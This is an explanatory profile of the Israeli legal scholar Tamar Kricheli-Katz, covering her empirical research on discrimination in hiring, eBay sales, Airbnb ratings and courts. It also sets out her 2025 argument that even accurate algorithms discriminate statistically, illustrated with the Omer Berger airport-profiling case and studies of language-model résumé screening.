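# Tamar Kricheli-Katz: career, research on discrimination, and views on algorithms

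## Training, posts and the kinds of discrimination she studies

Tamar Kricheli-Katz is a law professor at Tel Aviv University who trained as a lawyer and then as a sociologist. Most of her research uses experiments, court records or data from online markets to find out when people treat others worse because of their group, and why. Her faculty profile, *Prof. Tamar Kricheli-Katz*, lists her fields as discrimination, inequality, contract law and empirical legal studies, which applies the quantitative methods of social science to law. In 2025 she and Noya Matalon, a law graduate of the same university, published an article in Hebrew on discrimination by algorithms, which is her fullest known statement on artificial intelligence.

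### Career

Kricheli-Katz earned her law degree (LL.B.) summa cum laude from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2001. She also went through Amirim, the university's interdisciplinary programme for outstanding students. She then clerked for Justice Theodor Or of the Supreme Court of Israel, and in 2003 she returned to his chambers for a year as a legal adviser, according to an early version of her CV. Stanford Law School awarded her a J.S.M., a master's degree for legal researchers, in 2005. The following year she began a doctorate in sociology at Stanford, which she finished in 2012.

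Her dissertation was titled *Choice, Responsibility and Labor Force Discrimination: The Cases of Homosexuality, Obesity, and Motherhood*. Many people think of all three, rightly or wrongly, as choices. The sociologists David Grusky, Shelley Correll, Paula England and Cecilia Ridgeway sat on the committee. She and Grusky also edited *The New Gilded Age* (2012), a collection of debates about inequality.

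She joined Tel Aviv University's Buchmann Faculty of Law in 2012 as a senior lecturer, and until 2016 she also held a post in the university's department of sociology and anthropology. She became an assistant professor in 2016 and an associate professor in 2022. Her curriculum vitae from August 2026 lists her as a full professor since that year (Kricheli-Katz, 2026). The May version still listed her as an associate professor (Kricheli-Katz, 2026), as do older pages such as ProMarket's *Tamar Kricheli Katz*. Her courses include contracts, evidence and anti-discrimination law, and from 2020 to 2024 she directed the executive master's programme that Tel Aviv runs with Northwestern University.

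Her main post outside the university is on the board of the American Law and Economics Association, a society of scholars who apply economics to law, where her term as a director runs from 2025 to 2029. The programme of its Chicago conference, *Thirty-Sixth Annual Meeting* (2026), lists her among the twelve directors for 2025–2026. She was also on the board of the Association for Civil Rights in Israel from 2019 to 2024.

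She has held visiting posts at the law schools of Virginia, Northwestern, Berkeley and, most recently, New York University, in the autumn of 2024. She won the Alon Scholarship for outstanding junior faculty in 2014 and the Heshin Prize for academic excellence in law in 2016. The Israel Science Foundation has given her two grants, of $120,000 for 2012–2016 and $100,000 for 2021–2026.

### Collaborators

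Most of her articles have co-authors. The most frequent is the economist Tali Regev, with whom she has published seven articles in English since 2016. They first studied what women and men earn when they sell on eBay. Later they studied how race affects users' reputations on the rental site Airbnb, and whether languages with grammatical gender put women at a disadvantage in mathematics.

Correll and Ridgeway, who supervised her, later wrote with her. Correll worked with her and Regev on a 2019 article about why buyers penalise women who sell. Ridgeway and Kricheli-Katz wrote in 2013 about how cultural beliefs about gender, race and class combine when people deal with one another, and they have also drafted a paper on how people respond to changes in gender relations.

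Her co-authors also include legal scholars. Ronen Avraham worked with her and Regev on a natural experiment about colorism, or discrimination based on skin shade, which compared people who tan with people who don't. He also wrote with her about a method for identifying who wrote unsigned US Supreme Court opinions. Oren Bar-Gill wrote with her about discrimination and the duration of contracts (2023). Yuval Feldman, of Bar-Ilan University, has done the most work with her on the theory of discrimination. In *The Human Mind and Human Rights* (2015), he and Kricheli-Katz complained that scholars from the different disciplines studying employment discrimination hardly talk to one another. They also attacked what they called the "one policy fits all" approach, in which lawmakers treat discrimination against all disadvantaged groups as the same.

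Eight years later they tested the complaint. In *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?* (2023), Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat had a large sample of Jewish Israelis play four games for money, each meant to isolate a different reason for treating a partner worse. The design assumes that these reasons are separate, and the theory that separates them comes largely from economics.

### Taste-based discrimination

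Discrimination, in the plain sense, means treating equals unequally. In *הפליה אנושית מול הפליה אלגוריתמית*, Kricheli-Katz and Matalon sort it by what drives the person who discriminates, which can be taste, stereotypes or statistics. They add that one act can have more than one of these causes.

Taste-based discrimination is treating people worse because one dislikes dealing with their group, even to one's own detriment. For example, an employer might turn away applicants she knows are excellent because she does not enjoy working with people of their origin. She is willing to lose money to avoid them.

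The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Economists then commonly assumed that employers look only at productivity, that workers ignore who their colleagues are, and that customers care only about the goods. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker recalled that he replaced these assumptions with "discrimination coefficients", numbers that measure the strength of a prejudice. An employer with a coefficient of *d* treats a wage of *w* for a member of the disliked group as though it were *w*(1 + *d*). If the wage is 100 and *d* is 0.2, the employer will pay someone from another group up to 120 for the same work.

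This is why Becker expected competition to gradually reduce such discrimination. An unprejudiced rival gets the same work for 100 and keeps the difference. As Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains, black workers earned less than white workers in his model, so unprejudiced employers could raise their profits by hiring them. If enough such employers entered the market, their demand would raise black workers' wages until the gap closed.

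The argument holds only if businesses actually compete and the prejudice belongs to the employer alone. Becker himself saw that customers could keep discrimination going. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon give the example of a restaurant that refuses to hire waiters of a certain sex, race or sexual orientation because its diners do not want them. The owner may not be prejudiced, but a competitor who hired those waiters would lose diners, so the market rewards discrimination. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon therefore support a legal ban that deters employers and marks the conduct as wrong, rather than leaving the matter to competition.

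Some tastes are moral, as when a person refuses to deal with a group because he thinks its behaviour or beliefs are wrong. A Colorado baker, for example, declined on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for two men. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in 2018, for reasons particular to the case. Feldman and colleagues treat this as a fourth kind, normative discrimination, whereas the article with Matalon counts it as a taste. The difference matters little for hiring, because either way the employer acts on an attitude rather than an estimate of how well the applicant would work. Kricheli-Katz is now studying with Avraham and Daniel Statman whether *303 Creative*, a later Supreme Court ruling in favour of a web designer who objected to same-sex weddings, made discrimination against interracial couples seem more legitimate.

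### Stereotype-based discrimination

Stereotype-based discrimination means treating people worse because of inaccurate beliefs about their group. An employer who discriminates in this way has nothing against the group itself.

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon take a hiring example from experiments on age by Dominic Abrams and colleagues. Participants chose between two candidates whom the researchers described as similarly qualified. One profile had skills that people associate with age, such as settling arguments and dealing politely with others, and the other had skills they associate with youth, such as creativity and using social media. The researchers didn't give the candidates' ages, but participants guessed them, and the more firmly they believed a candidate was young, the more they preferred that candidate. In one study, 80% chose the "younger" profile.

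People hold on to stereotypes partly because they are useful. They are among the shared scripts that let strangers get through a job interview or a visit to the bank without working out from scratch how to behave. Some economists expect competition to remove mistaken stereotypes too, since an employer who underrates women will lose good workers to one who does not. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon doubt this, because an employer who acts on a stereotype without noticing has no reason to correct it, and when the people it describes also believe it and behave accordingly, the evidence against it becomes hard to see. This objection is weaker than the one about customers, because it gives a reason to expect slow correction but doesn't rule out that an employer could profit from correcting the mistake.

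### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination is judging a person by a generalisation about their group that is accurate on average. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon call such generalisations "statistically accurate but normatively undesirable" in *Discrimination by People and by Algorithms*, the English abstract of their article. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow introduced the concept in the early 1970s, partly because theories that attributed discrimination to prejudice seemed incomplete. An employer with no prejudice might still prefer men if she did not know how productive each applicant was but knew that men were more productive on average in that job.

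Phelps compared an employer who uses applicants' race or sex to estimate their ability to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have been the better choice, but the rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants is hard enough and the hotel's restaurant is worse at least half the time.

In its simplest form the model is a weighted average. The employer has an applicant's test score, knows that the test is imperfect, and corrects the score towards the average of the applicant's group:

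expected ability = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group average

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the test is more reliable. Suppose two applicants, Dana and Ruth, both score 80, and γ is 0.6. If the average is 70 in Dana's group and 60 in Ruth's, the employer expects 76 from Dana and 72 from Ruth, so Dana gets the job despite their identical scores. A more reliable test would raise γ and narrow the gap, but better tests cost money, and the employer saves this screening cost by relying on the group average.

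The same two applicants show how similar the three kinds can look. If Ruth's group does average 60, she faces statistical discrimination. If it averages 70 and the employer only believes it averages 60, the discrimination is stereotype-based. If the employer expects 76 from both women but hires Dana because she would rather not work with Ruth's group, the discrimination is taste-based. In all three cases, an outsider sees that Ruth was as good as Dana and did not get the job.

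Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) observe in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that economists have often worked with only two of these categories, taste and statistics. The title refers to the case where the employer's figure is wrong, and the subtitle calls telling the cases apart "an identification problem". That problem is far from solved. In *Race Discrimination*, a review of the economic research, Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020) found substantial evidence that discrimination exists but little knowledge of how much of the disparity between groups it causes. They also argue that economists overlook how disparities and discrimination reinforce each other. Even an accurate group average of 60 may therefore be the product of earlier discrimination.

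Competition does not curb statistical discrimination, because an employer who uses correct averages makes fewer mistakes than one who ignores them and spends less than one who tests everybody thoroughly. Some economists conclude that the law should not restrict the practice, but Israeli law does. Its statutes distinguish cases by protected trait and by area of life, such as work or the sale of goods, but not by whether the employer acted from taste, a mistake or a correct average.

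Israel's Supreme Court applied this in 2000 to the airline El Al, whose flight attendants had to retire at 60 while its other employees could stay until 65. El Al argued that attendants over 60 would have trouble getting passengers out in an emergency. It had also wanted a young-looking crew because passengers expected one, which is an example of Becker's problem of customer taste. The court found unlawful age discrimination. El Al could dismiss attendants only based on their individual fitness, and if it chose to test fitness, it had to pay for regular tests of attendants of every age.

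## Her studies of how people discriminate

Israeli law treats the three kinds of discrimination alike, but Kricheli-Katz's empirical studies try to tell them apart. She usually keeps what is offered the same, such as a job applicant's qualifications, a new iPod or a holiday flat, and compares how people respond when different kinds of people offer it. This method is good at detecting unequal treatment of equals but less good at separating the motives for it.

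### Traits that people see as chosen

In her earliest studies, she examined whether people discriminate more when they think a person chose the trait in question. In Stanford University's *The cost of choosing motherhood*, her short summary of her dissertation, she compares someone who loses a home to a wildfire with someone who loses it to gambling debts. Most people feel more sympathy for the first. She suspected that employers react to mothers in a similar way.

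Her explanation draws on a model by the psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman, in which people suppress their prejudices until they find a justification for expressing them. An employer may suspect that mothers are less committed to their jobs but not act on the suspicion because doing so seems unfair. If the employer also believes that mothers chose their situation, doing so may no longer seem unfair.

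In *Choice, Discrimination, and the Motherhood Penalty* (2012), Kricheli-Katz first tested this on the wages of 161,666 employed American women from five survey years between 1988 and 2004. No survey measured how far people in each state regarded motherhood as a choice, so she used three stand-ins: the share of women without children at home, the legal abortion rate, and whether the state paid for poor women's abortions without restriction. In simplified form, her model has two steps:

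log hourly wage = *a* + *b* × mother + controls

*b* = *c* + *d* × choice + state controls

Here "mother" is 1 for a woman with a child under 18 at home and 0 for anyone else, so a negative *b* is the wage penalty for motherhood in a given state and year. A negative *d* means the penalty is larger where motherhood looks more like a choice. Kricheli-Katz found a negative and statistically significant *d* with all three stand-ins. Women as a whole earned more in states that scored high on them, but mothers there were further behind other women. The larger penalty is surprising because these states tend to be more liberal. She used presidential election results to control for states' politics, and also controlled for women's education and occupations and for the state's economy.

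However, the wage data cannot establish discrimination or identify its kind, because they contain no information on work experience. Where childlessness is more acceptable, women without children may also be the most committed to their careers, in which case the wider wage gap would partly reflect real differences in their work. Kricheli-Katz acknowledged this and added an experiment.

She told 40 undergraduates that they were taking part in three unrelated studies. In the first, a supposed reading test, one group read an essay arguing that people always have a choice, including about having children. The other group's essay argued that biology, culture and luck leave people little choice. After a word-association task meant to hide the connection between the essays and what followed, everyone compared two equally qualified women applying for a marketing job. One woman's résumé mentioned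 that she coordinated a parent-teacher association, and the other's that she raised funds for a neighbourhood association. The students recommended a salary for each, between $135,000 and $180,000, and chose one to hire.

Among those who had read that people always have a choice, 71% hired the woman without children, compared with 37% of those who had read about constraints. On average, the first group offered mothers $6,429 less than non-mothers, and the second offered them $5,105 more. These effects are large, but each group had about 20 students, so one person's decision shifts the hiring figures by about five percentage points. The study also had no group that read neither essay, which makes it hard to tell how much the first essay increased discrimination and how much the second reduced it. Kricheli-Katz partly addressed this by showing that the first group hired mothers significantly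 less than half the time.

The applications were equally good, so the students' decisions can't reflect a real difference in qualifications. The students may have thought the mother responsible for her situation and therefore less deserving, which is close to what Kricheli-Katz and Feldman later called normative discrimination. But the essay on choice may also have led them to expect less work from mothers, a belief about productivity whose accuracy the experiment can't test. Kricheli-Katz conceded that neither the wage analysis nor the experiment fully separates the two explanations.

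The next year she published a similar experiment, *Choice-Based Discrimination* (2013), which covered gay men and obese men as well as mothers. When she presented the trait as voluntary, participants penalised all three groups in hiring and salary and rated them less competent than equally qualified applicants. The competence ratings suggest that beliefs about how well these applicants would work contributed to the penalties, although people may lower a rating to justify a decision they have already made.

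Interviews with employers in the San Francisco Bay Area also support the moral explanation. According to a project report by Correll and Kricheli-Katz, all the employers thought it appropriate to take people's choices into account in employment decisions. They often brought up sexual orientation, weight and motherhood unprompted as examples of lifestyle choices. They said they respected such choices but that people should bear the consequences.

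Kricheli-Katz disagrees with them on the law. In her dissertation, which Stanford catalogues as *Choice-based discrimination*, she argued that a trait may deserve legal protection even if people choose it, because some chosen traits are central to a person's identity and dignity, and others are socially desirable, so it makes little sense to let people lose out for having them.

Later research on mothers gives more weight to beliefs about work. For *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?* (2025), El Haj surveyed 452 recruiters in Flanders and found that they expected mothers to be less ambitious, less flexible, absent more often and more reluctant to work overtime. It remains uncertain how common the penalty is. Paths2Include (2025), a European research project, reports that most experiments find a motherhood penalty in hiring, but that a meta-analysis found it fairly small and that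 the evidence is clearer for the United States than for Europe.

### Prices on eBay

*How Many Cents on the Dollar?* (2016), by Kricheli-Katz and Regev, compares what women and men earn when they sell the same product on eBay, such as new iPods of the same model. This avoids a problem with wage data, where it is hard to rule out that two workers differ in productivity. eBay gave the researchers records of 1,106,741 sales of 420 popular products by private American sellers between 2009 and 2012. Women made up 23% of the sellers. The price comparison uses only the auctions, about 615,000 sales, because a seller can't bargain once an auction has begun.

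Kricheli-Katz and Regev compared women and men who sold the same product in the same condition. They controlled for the seller's reputation and experience, the starting price, any hidden minimum price, the photographs and the date. Women received 0.89 fewer bids per auction, and their final prices were 5.3% lower. For new goods, women received about 80 cents for every dollar a man received, a gap of 19.7%. For used goods, they received 97 cents, a gap of 2.9%. Controlling for how positively sellers described their goods hardly changed these figures.

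The 80-cent figure is the cleaner comparison, since used goods differ in ways the data don't capture. But it covers the smaller part of the market, because most private sellers on eBay sell used goods. The gap also varied between products, and Kricheli-Katz and Regev could find no pattern. For gift cards, which have their value stated on them, the gap was 6.8%. Other researchers cannot easily check the figures, because the agreement with eBay bars even Kricheli-Katz and Regev from using the data again.

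eBay doesn't tell buyers whether a seller is a man or a woman. They can often guess from the username or from the other things the person is selling, such as women's clothes. To test this, Kricheli-Katz and Regev showed the profiles of 100 real sellers to 400 people, each of whom looked at five. The participants identified the seller's sex correctly in 1,127 of 2,000 cases, got it wrong in 170 and couldn't tell in 701. Since many buyers apparently don't know whom they are buying from, the gap may be larger in markets where they do.

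In another experiment, Kricheli-Katz and Regev asked 116 people how much they would pay for a $100 Amazon gift card. People who read that Alison was selling it said they would pay $83.34 on average, compared with $87.42 for those who read that the seller was Brad. The difference, just under 5%, is close to the 6.8% difference for real gift cards on eBay, although nobody in the experiment had to spend any money.

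In *Competence, Desert and Trust* (2017), the two then looked for the reasons. They gave other participants one extra piece of information about Alison or Brad. Some read that buyers had rated the seller competent in all of 1,021 transactions, and others read that buyers had rated the seller trustworthy. A third group read that the seller had received the card as thanks for volunteer work, which was meant to show that the seller deserved the money.

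| Information about the seller | Brad | Alison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $87.42 | $83.34 | $4.08 |
| Competent | $88.00 | $87.63 | $0.37 |
| Trustworthy | $88.89 | $83.57 | $5.32 |
| Received the card for volunteering | $82.26 | $80.12 | $2.14 |

Kricheli-Katz and Regev concluded that buyers pay women less because they think women less competent and less entitled to the money, and that trust has nothing to do with it. The evidence on competence is the more convincing, because there the difference almost disappears. In the volunteering groups it only halves, and both sellers get less than they would with no information at all. The groups were small, with between 28 and 59 people each. The 2017 article is also not a separate confirmation of the basic gap, since the groups without extra information match those of the 2016 experiment in both size and average price. Kricheli-Katz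 returned to the question in the 2019 article with Regev and Correll, *Why Are Women Penalized in Product Markets?*

Accurate statistical discrimination is unlikely to explain the eBay gap. Women had slightly better reputations than men, and buyers who rated their purchases were as satisfied with women as with men. A buyer who expected worse service from a woman was therefore mistaken on average. The remaining explanations are stereotypes and taste. The result for competence favours stereotypes, because someone who disliked buying from women would have no reason to pay Alison more after learning that she was good at selling.

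Eyal Zamir, a law professor at the Hebrew University, reviewed the study in 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. He found the results troubling but doubted that they point to any remedy. Female buyers discriminate against female sellers, just as men do. A bidder may also offer a woman less only because the other bidders do, and Zamir asked whether that is morally wrong. Even if it is, a law against it would restrict how private people spend their money, and he did not see what the government or eBay could do instead. He guessed that the discrimination is at least partly unconscious, which would make a ban even harder to apply.

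Two other experiments on eBay complicate the finding. Cotropia, Masur and Schwartz (2023) sold baseball cards there and let buyers see the seller's hand and name. Women got higher prices than men, which the researchers attributed to both statistical and taste-based discrimination. Their experiment controlled which sex the buyer saw, whereas Kricheli-Katz and Regev had to rely on statistical controls, but it covered only one product. In *The effect of competition on discrimination in online markets*, von Essen and Karlsson had half of the sellers show their names in their usernames. Some buyers meant to discriminate, but competition kept them from affecting the outcome. Becker's theory would predict this for an auction, because two bidders who don't care who the seller is can push the price up to its usual level. A gap as large as 20% would therefore require either widespread bias among bidders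 or few bidders.

### Ratings on Airbnb

The eBay study treated a seller's feedback score as a fair measure of quality. Kricheli-Katz and Regev later asked whether such scores are racially biased. Other researchers had hoped that ratings would reduce discrimination by giving people better information than a stereotype. In one experiment on Airbnb, hosts accepted guests with Black-sounding names less often, but the difference disappeared when the guests had a review.

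A low rating could mean that guests are biased or that the flat is worse. To separate the two, Kricheli-Katz and Regev looked at 542 rentals in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston listed on both Airbnb and a rival site, HomeAway. When they collected the data in 2019, Airbnb required hosts to show a photograph and a first name, while most HomeAway listings had no photograph of the host. The property was the same on both sites, but usually only Airbnb's guests could tell the host's race before they arrived.

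They could not simply compare a Black host's two ratings, because Airbnb's guests give higher ratings in general. They therefore subtracted the difference between the sites for other hosts:

effect of visible race = (Airbnb − HomeAway, Black hosts) − (Airbnb − HomeAway, other hosts)

In the conference draft of *Biased Reputations* (2025), Black hosts scored about the same on Airbnb and HomeAway, while other hosts scored 0.17 points higher on Airbnb, on a five-point scale. With controls for differences between the two listings, such as price and number of photographs, the gap between the groups is about 0.2 points. That is large for a site where the average rating is 4.76 and most ratings are close to it. But the estimate is imprecise because only about 8% of the rentals, or some 43, had a Black host. Depending on the controls, it falls just inside or just outside the usual threshold for statistical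 significance.

The method also assumes that guests on the two sites have similar tastes in property. If Airbnb's guests cared more about something that Black hosts' flats lacked, the result would look the same. As evidence against this, Kricheli-Katz and Regev found that Airbnb's guests did not book Black hosts' properties any less. They also asked 497 people to rate an imaginary stay in a well-located but poorly cleaned studio. The average rating was 3.39 when the host had a white-sounding name and 3.26 when he had a Black-sounding one, with the largest difference in the score for cleanliness. In a second experiment, 592 people were asked what they expected before any stay. They expected less from Black men and white women than from white men, but about as much from Black women.

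Kricheli-Katz and Regev attribute the lower ratings to stereotypes that unconsciously affect how guests see a stay. The data fit this explanation better than statistical discrimination. On HomeAway, where race was mostly hidden, the Black hosts in the sample had better ratings than other hosts, so an accurate generalisation would have favoured them. Taste-based discrimination is harder to rule out. The bookings suggest that guests weren't avoiding Black hosts, but a guest who had booked for the location could still have rated a host lower out of dislike.

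Biased ratings can also lead people with no prejudice to discriminate. A traveller who looks only at the scores will prefer a white host to an equally good Black one, and any program that sorts listings by rating will rank the white host higher. Kricheli-Katz and Regev estimate that the lower scores cost a Black host about $660 a year. They calculated this by multiplying the rating gap by the roughly $3,000 in yearly revenue associated with one extra point, and did not observe the loss directly.

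One remedy is to hide hosts' photographs, but guests might form the same judgement when they meet the host. Similarly, studies of anonymous job applications in Sweden found that they helped both women and ethnic minorities get interviews, but only women still benefited at the final hiring stage. Another option is an official mark of quality, such as Airbnb's Superhost badge. According to *Market Design Choices, Racial Discrimination, and Equitable Microentrepreneurship in Digital Marketplaces*, such a mark may reduce statistical discrimination by making a host's individual quality easier to judge. But Airbnb awards the badge partly based on ratings, so biased guests could keep a good host from getting it.

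### Caseloads in Israeli courts

*Judging fast or slow* (2023), by Kricheli-Katz and Keren Weinshall, examines whether judges discriminate less when they have more time. In 2012 Israel appointed six senior registrars to two of its six magistrates' court districts, for reasons unrelated to the performance of the judges there, and the number of civil cases per judge fell substantially. Jewish and Arab women who sued became more likely to win and recovered more money, and Arab men recovered a larger share of what they claimed. Kricheli-Katz and Weinshall infer that judges rely less on stereotypes when they can spend longer on a case, though the paper also considers other possible explanations, including changes in how often litigants settle or withdraw and in how judges guard against appeals. The findings would fit statistical discrimination equally well. A judge who learns more about a case,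 like an employer with a more reliable test, gives less weight to the group average, whether or not that average is correct. Dislike of a group is a less likely explanation, since extra time would not obviously reduce it.

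## Her account of how algorithms discriminate

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon argue that replacing human decision-makers with algorithms may reduce discrimination that comes from taste or stereotypes but cannot avoid statistical discrimination. Their article appeared in Law, Society & Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2025), a volume on AI and Israeli law, in the part about adapting existing law. It deals with automated decision-making, in which an algorithm decides without human involvement, for example, whether a person gets a job interview or what she pays for insurance.

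The article opens with a quotation from Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner. She told the BBC in June 2023 that the danger of AI was not only discrimination but also that people would not be seen as who they really are. The article cites a newspaper report for this, whose headline said she considered discrimination a bigger risk than human extinction. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon do not make that comparison themselves.

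### Where bias enters

The article follows a decision through three stages: data collection, training and prediction. Its main example is a university that wants a model to pick the applicants who will do best in their studies.

The university collects data from its records of past students. It has to choose a measure of success, such as grades, and that choice is open to dispute. If its admissions officers used to reject applicants from some group, the records will contain few students from that group, and the information on those few may be incomplete or wrong.

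In training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the records as closely as possible. If the records reflect biased decisions, a model that fits them well will repeat the bias. It may then reject an outstanding applicant from an underrepresented group because it gives too much weight to her group's poor record of admission. Something similar happened in Britain in 2020, when an algorithm predicted pupils' grades after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. It gave too much weight to the school's ranking and too little to the pupil's own achievements, so it favored pupils at better-off schools.

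At the prediction stage, people apply the finished model to new cases. Even a good model can go wrong if they use it for something it wasn't built for. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon imagine that the city of Tel Aviv builds a model from its own schools' data to decide which children deserve a scholarship for academic excellence. The model works very well there, but if the education ministry used it for the whole country, it could discriminate against children in other cities and in poorer areas. The results of such decisions may also become training data for later models, which strengthens the bias over time.

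In all these examples the data are incomplete, distorted or taken from the wrong place, so better data would help. The article's main argument is about what happens when the data are accurate.

### Why accurate systems still discriminate

The argument has four premises:

1. Algorithms generalise. They judge a person by what was true of other people who resemble her in the data.
2. Groups differ in the real world, and accurate data contain these differences.
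3. Deleting a protected trait, such as sex, does not remove the differences, because other data serve as proxies for it.
4. It is nearly impossible to trace which piece of data produced a particular result, so nobody can simply find the proxies and delete them as well.

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon conclude that even an accurate system will discriminate statistically, and will do so more precisely as its data improve. They write in their English abstract that artificial intelligence "inherently performs statistical generalizations". They add that the groups it disadvantages are not always ones the law protects.

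Some proxies, such as a postcode, are familiar. Others are harder to recognise, and the article mentions hobbies, taste in music, working hours, browsing habits and the wording of a CV. It also cites a 2020 report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American organisation, about students with otherwise identical data who faced different interest rates and fees depending on their college. College was correlated with race, so a lender could treat racial groups differently without knowing anybody's race.

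Dana and Ruth, the two applicants with equal scores, show how much a proxy can reveal. With γ, the weight on an applicant's own score, still at 0.6, an employer who knows their groups expects 76 from Dana and 72 from Ruth. Suppose the employer deletes the data on group membership but keeps the postcodes, and 90% of the people in each woman's postcode belong to her group, while the rest belong to the other. The average is then 69 in Dana's postcode and 61 in Ruth's. A program that uses those averages predicts 75.6 for Dana and 72.4 for Ruth, so deleting the trait has only narrowed the gap from 4 points to 3.2. More generally, if *q* is the share of people in each postcode who belong to its main group:

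gap = (1 − γ) × (2*q* − 1) × difference between the group averages

With *q* at 0.5, the postcode reveals nothing about the trait and the gap disappears. If several proxies together raise *q* to 0.99, the gap is 3.92, almost as large as if the employer had kept the trait. Deleting the proxies too would reduce the gap, but according to the article, they may also contain information the employer needs to predict who will do well.

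More data about groups sharpen the effect by making the averages and the proxies more accurate, but more data about the applicant herself weaken it, as a more reliable test does. At a γ of 0.9, Dana and Ruth would be only one point apart even if the employer knew their groups, and with a perfect test they would be level. A large dataset usually contains both kinds of information, so it does not necessarily increase statistical discrimination in the sense of judging an individual by her group.

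But even a perfect test would not make the groups' results equal. If Ruth's group really does average 60, fewer of its members will score high enough to be hired. The article's conclusion is therefore better supported as a claim about gaps between groups than as a claim about how an algorithm treats two equally good applicants. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon don't separate the two claims clearly, although they define discrimination as the unequal treatment of equals.

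### The Omer Berger case

The article's main example of a decision that nobody could trace comes from the case of Omer Berger, an Israeli with no criminal record who landed at Ben Gurion Airport on a flight from Romania. Police searched him because his name was on a list of passengers whom an algorithm had linked to drug offences. Police found the drug GBL in his belongings, and prosecutors charged him, according to *Israeli Court Criticizes Israel Police for Use of AI Tools*, a summary of the case by the law firm Barnea Lande.

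The system had been running since 2014. Calcalist's *Israel Police using controversial profiling algorithm at airport in fight against drugs* reports that the system looked for patterns among people police had caught in the past and compared passengers with them. It could draw on government data such as a person's sex, place of residence and marital status. An officer then chose whom to search from the resulting list.

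Berger asked the district court to make the police disclose how the system worked. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon write that the police could not tell which data the algorithm had taken into account or how much weight it gave them. According to *Israeli Court Criticizes Predictive AI Output for Being Unexplainable and Unjustifiable* (2023), by Gornitzky, another law firm, the police could name the data but not the weights. In both accounts, the police could not explain why the algorithm had picked Berger. The judge did not think the officer's part in the process solved the problem, since the officer's own biases might add to the algorithm's.

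In September 2022 the district court ordered the state to disclose much more, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. The dispute was about disclosing evidence, and the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the system was lawful, as Kricheli-Katz and Matalon mention in a footnote. In May 2024 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), on whose board Kricheli-Katz sat until that year, challenged the system directly. According to ACRI's *Using AI in Airport Policing Decisions* (2024), the state replied that police had stopped using the system in April 2022, about five months before the district court's ruling. The High Court dismissed the petition in November 2024, after the state said it did not intend to use the system at the airport again.

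The case is good evidence that an algorithm's decision can be impossible to explain, but not that the algorithm discriminated, because nobody showed that it singled out a protected group. Some of the obscurity was also not technical, since the police could have told the court more if they had kept proper records. Barnea Lande reports that officers testified that they had no written procedure for supervising the system and that nobody checked its output. Gornitzky adds that it was unclear whether anyone had ever validated the system.

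In *Transparency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, another article in the same volume, Ken-Dror Feldman, Sadan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about tracing bias. They argue that records of the training data, together with audits, can reveal where a model goes wrong. They give the example of a model that learned to tell wolves from dogs using photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow. The model then mistook a dog in the snow for a wolf, and anyone who looked at the training photographs could see why. Finding such a pattern in a model is easier than explaining one decision about one person, which is what Berger wanted. Even the pattern might be hard to see if the model relied on hundreds of weak proxies instead of snow.

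The law can also make it hard to obtain an algorithm. Ken-Dror Feldman and colleagues describe the case of Har Shemesh, an Israeli cooperative that discovered that a computer, not a tax official, had decided to fine it. In 2018 the cooperative requested the algorithm under the Freedom of Information Law, and the tax authority refused. The case reached the Supreme Court twice, but the court never settled whether an algorithm counts as "information" under that law.

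### What algorithms do better than people

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon do not argue that people decide more fairly than algorithms, and they consider algorithms better in one respect. An algorithm feels no dislike, so it won't reject a good worker to avoid her group. People's likes and dislikes can still influence its decisions indirectly, through the programmers or through past decisions in the data.

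Customers' tastes are a bigger problem than the article suggests. If diners spend less when certain waiters serve them, an algorithm meant to increase sales will learn from the restaurant's sales figures to avoid those waiters. The figures would be accurate but would still pass on the diners' prejudice, much as Airbnb ratings can pass on guests' bias to a program.

Stereotypes also get into the data through past decisions, and an algorithm can repeat them on a far larger scale than any one employer could. But they are easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person, who may not know she holds them. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon mainly recommend using accurate data that don't reflect human bias.

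The article also describes ways of correcting data before training. Developers can relabel borderline cases, for example by marking a narrowly rejected job applicant as accepted. They can also delete some cases and duplicate others, so that the model gives less weight to biased decisions. These corrections take judgement, and developers may introduce their own biases. The article therefore cites other researchers' recommendation that the teams that build and run such systems should be diverse.

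Another check is to switch a trait at random in the training data, for example from female to male, and measure how much the results change. If they change a lot, the trait has an undue influence. If they barely change, the program doesn't use the trait directly, but it may still rely on a proxy. In the example of Dana and Ruth, a program that uses only postcodes would make the same predictions even if the groups recorded in the data were switched, and Ruth would still be 3.2 points behind.

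### Language models that screen job applicants

Kricheli-Katz and Matalon mostly have in mind programs that learn from records of past decisions and outcomes. A language model learns largely from general text, which contains stereotypes as well as facts, so its preferences may not be accurate even on average.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how several widely used models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

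Karvonen and Marks (2025) got a partly different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective, the language models favoured women over men and Black over white applicants, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

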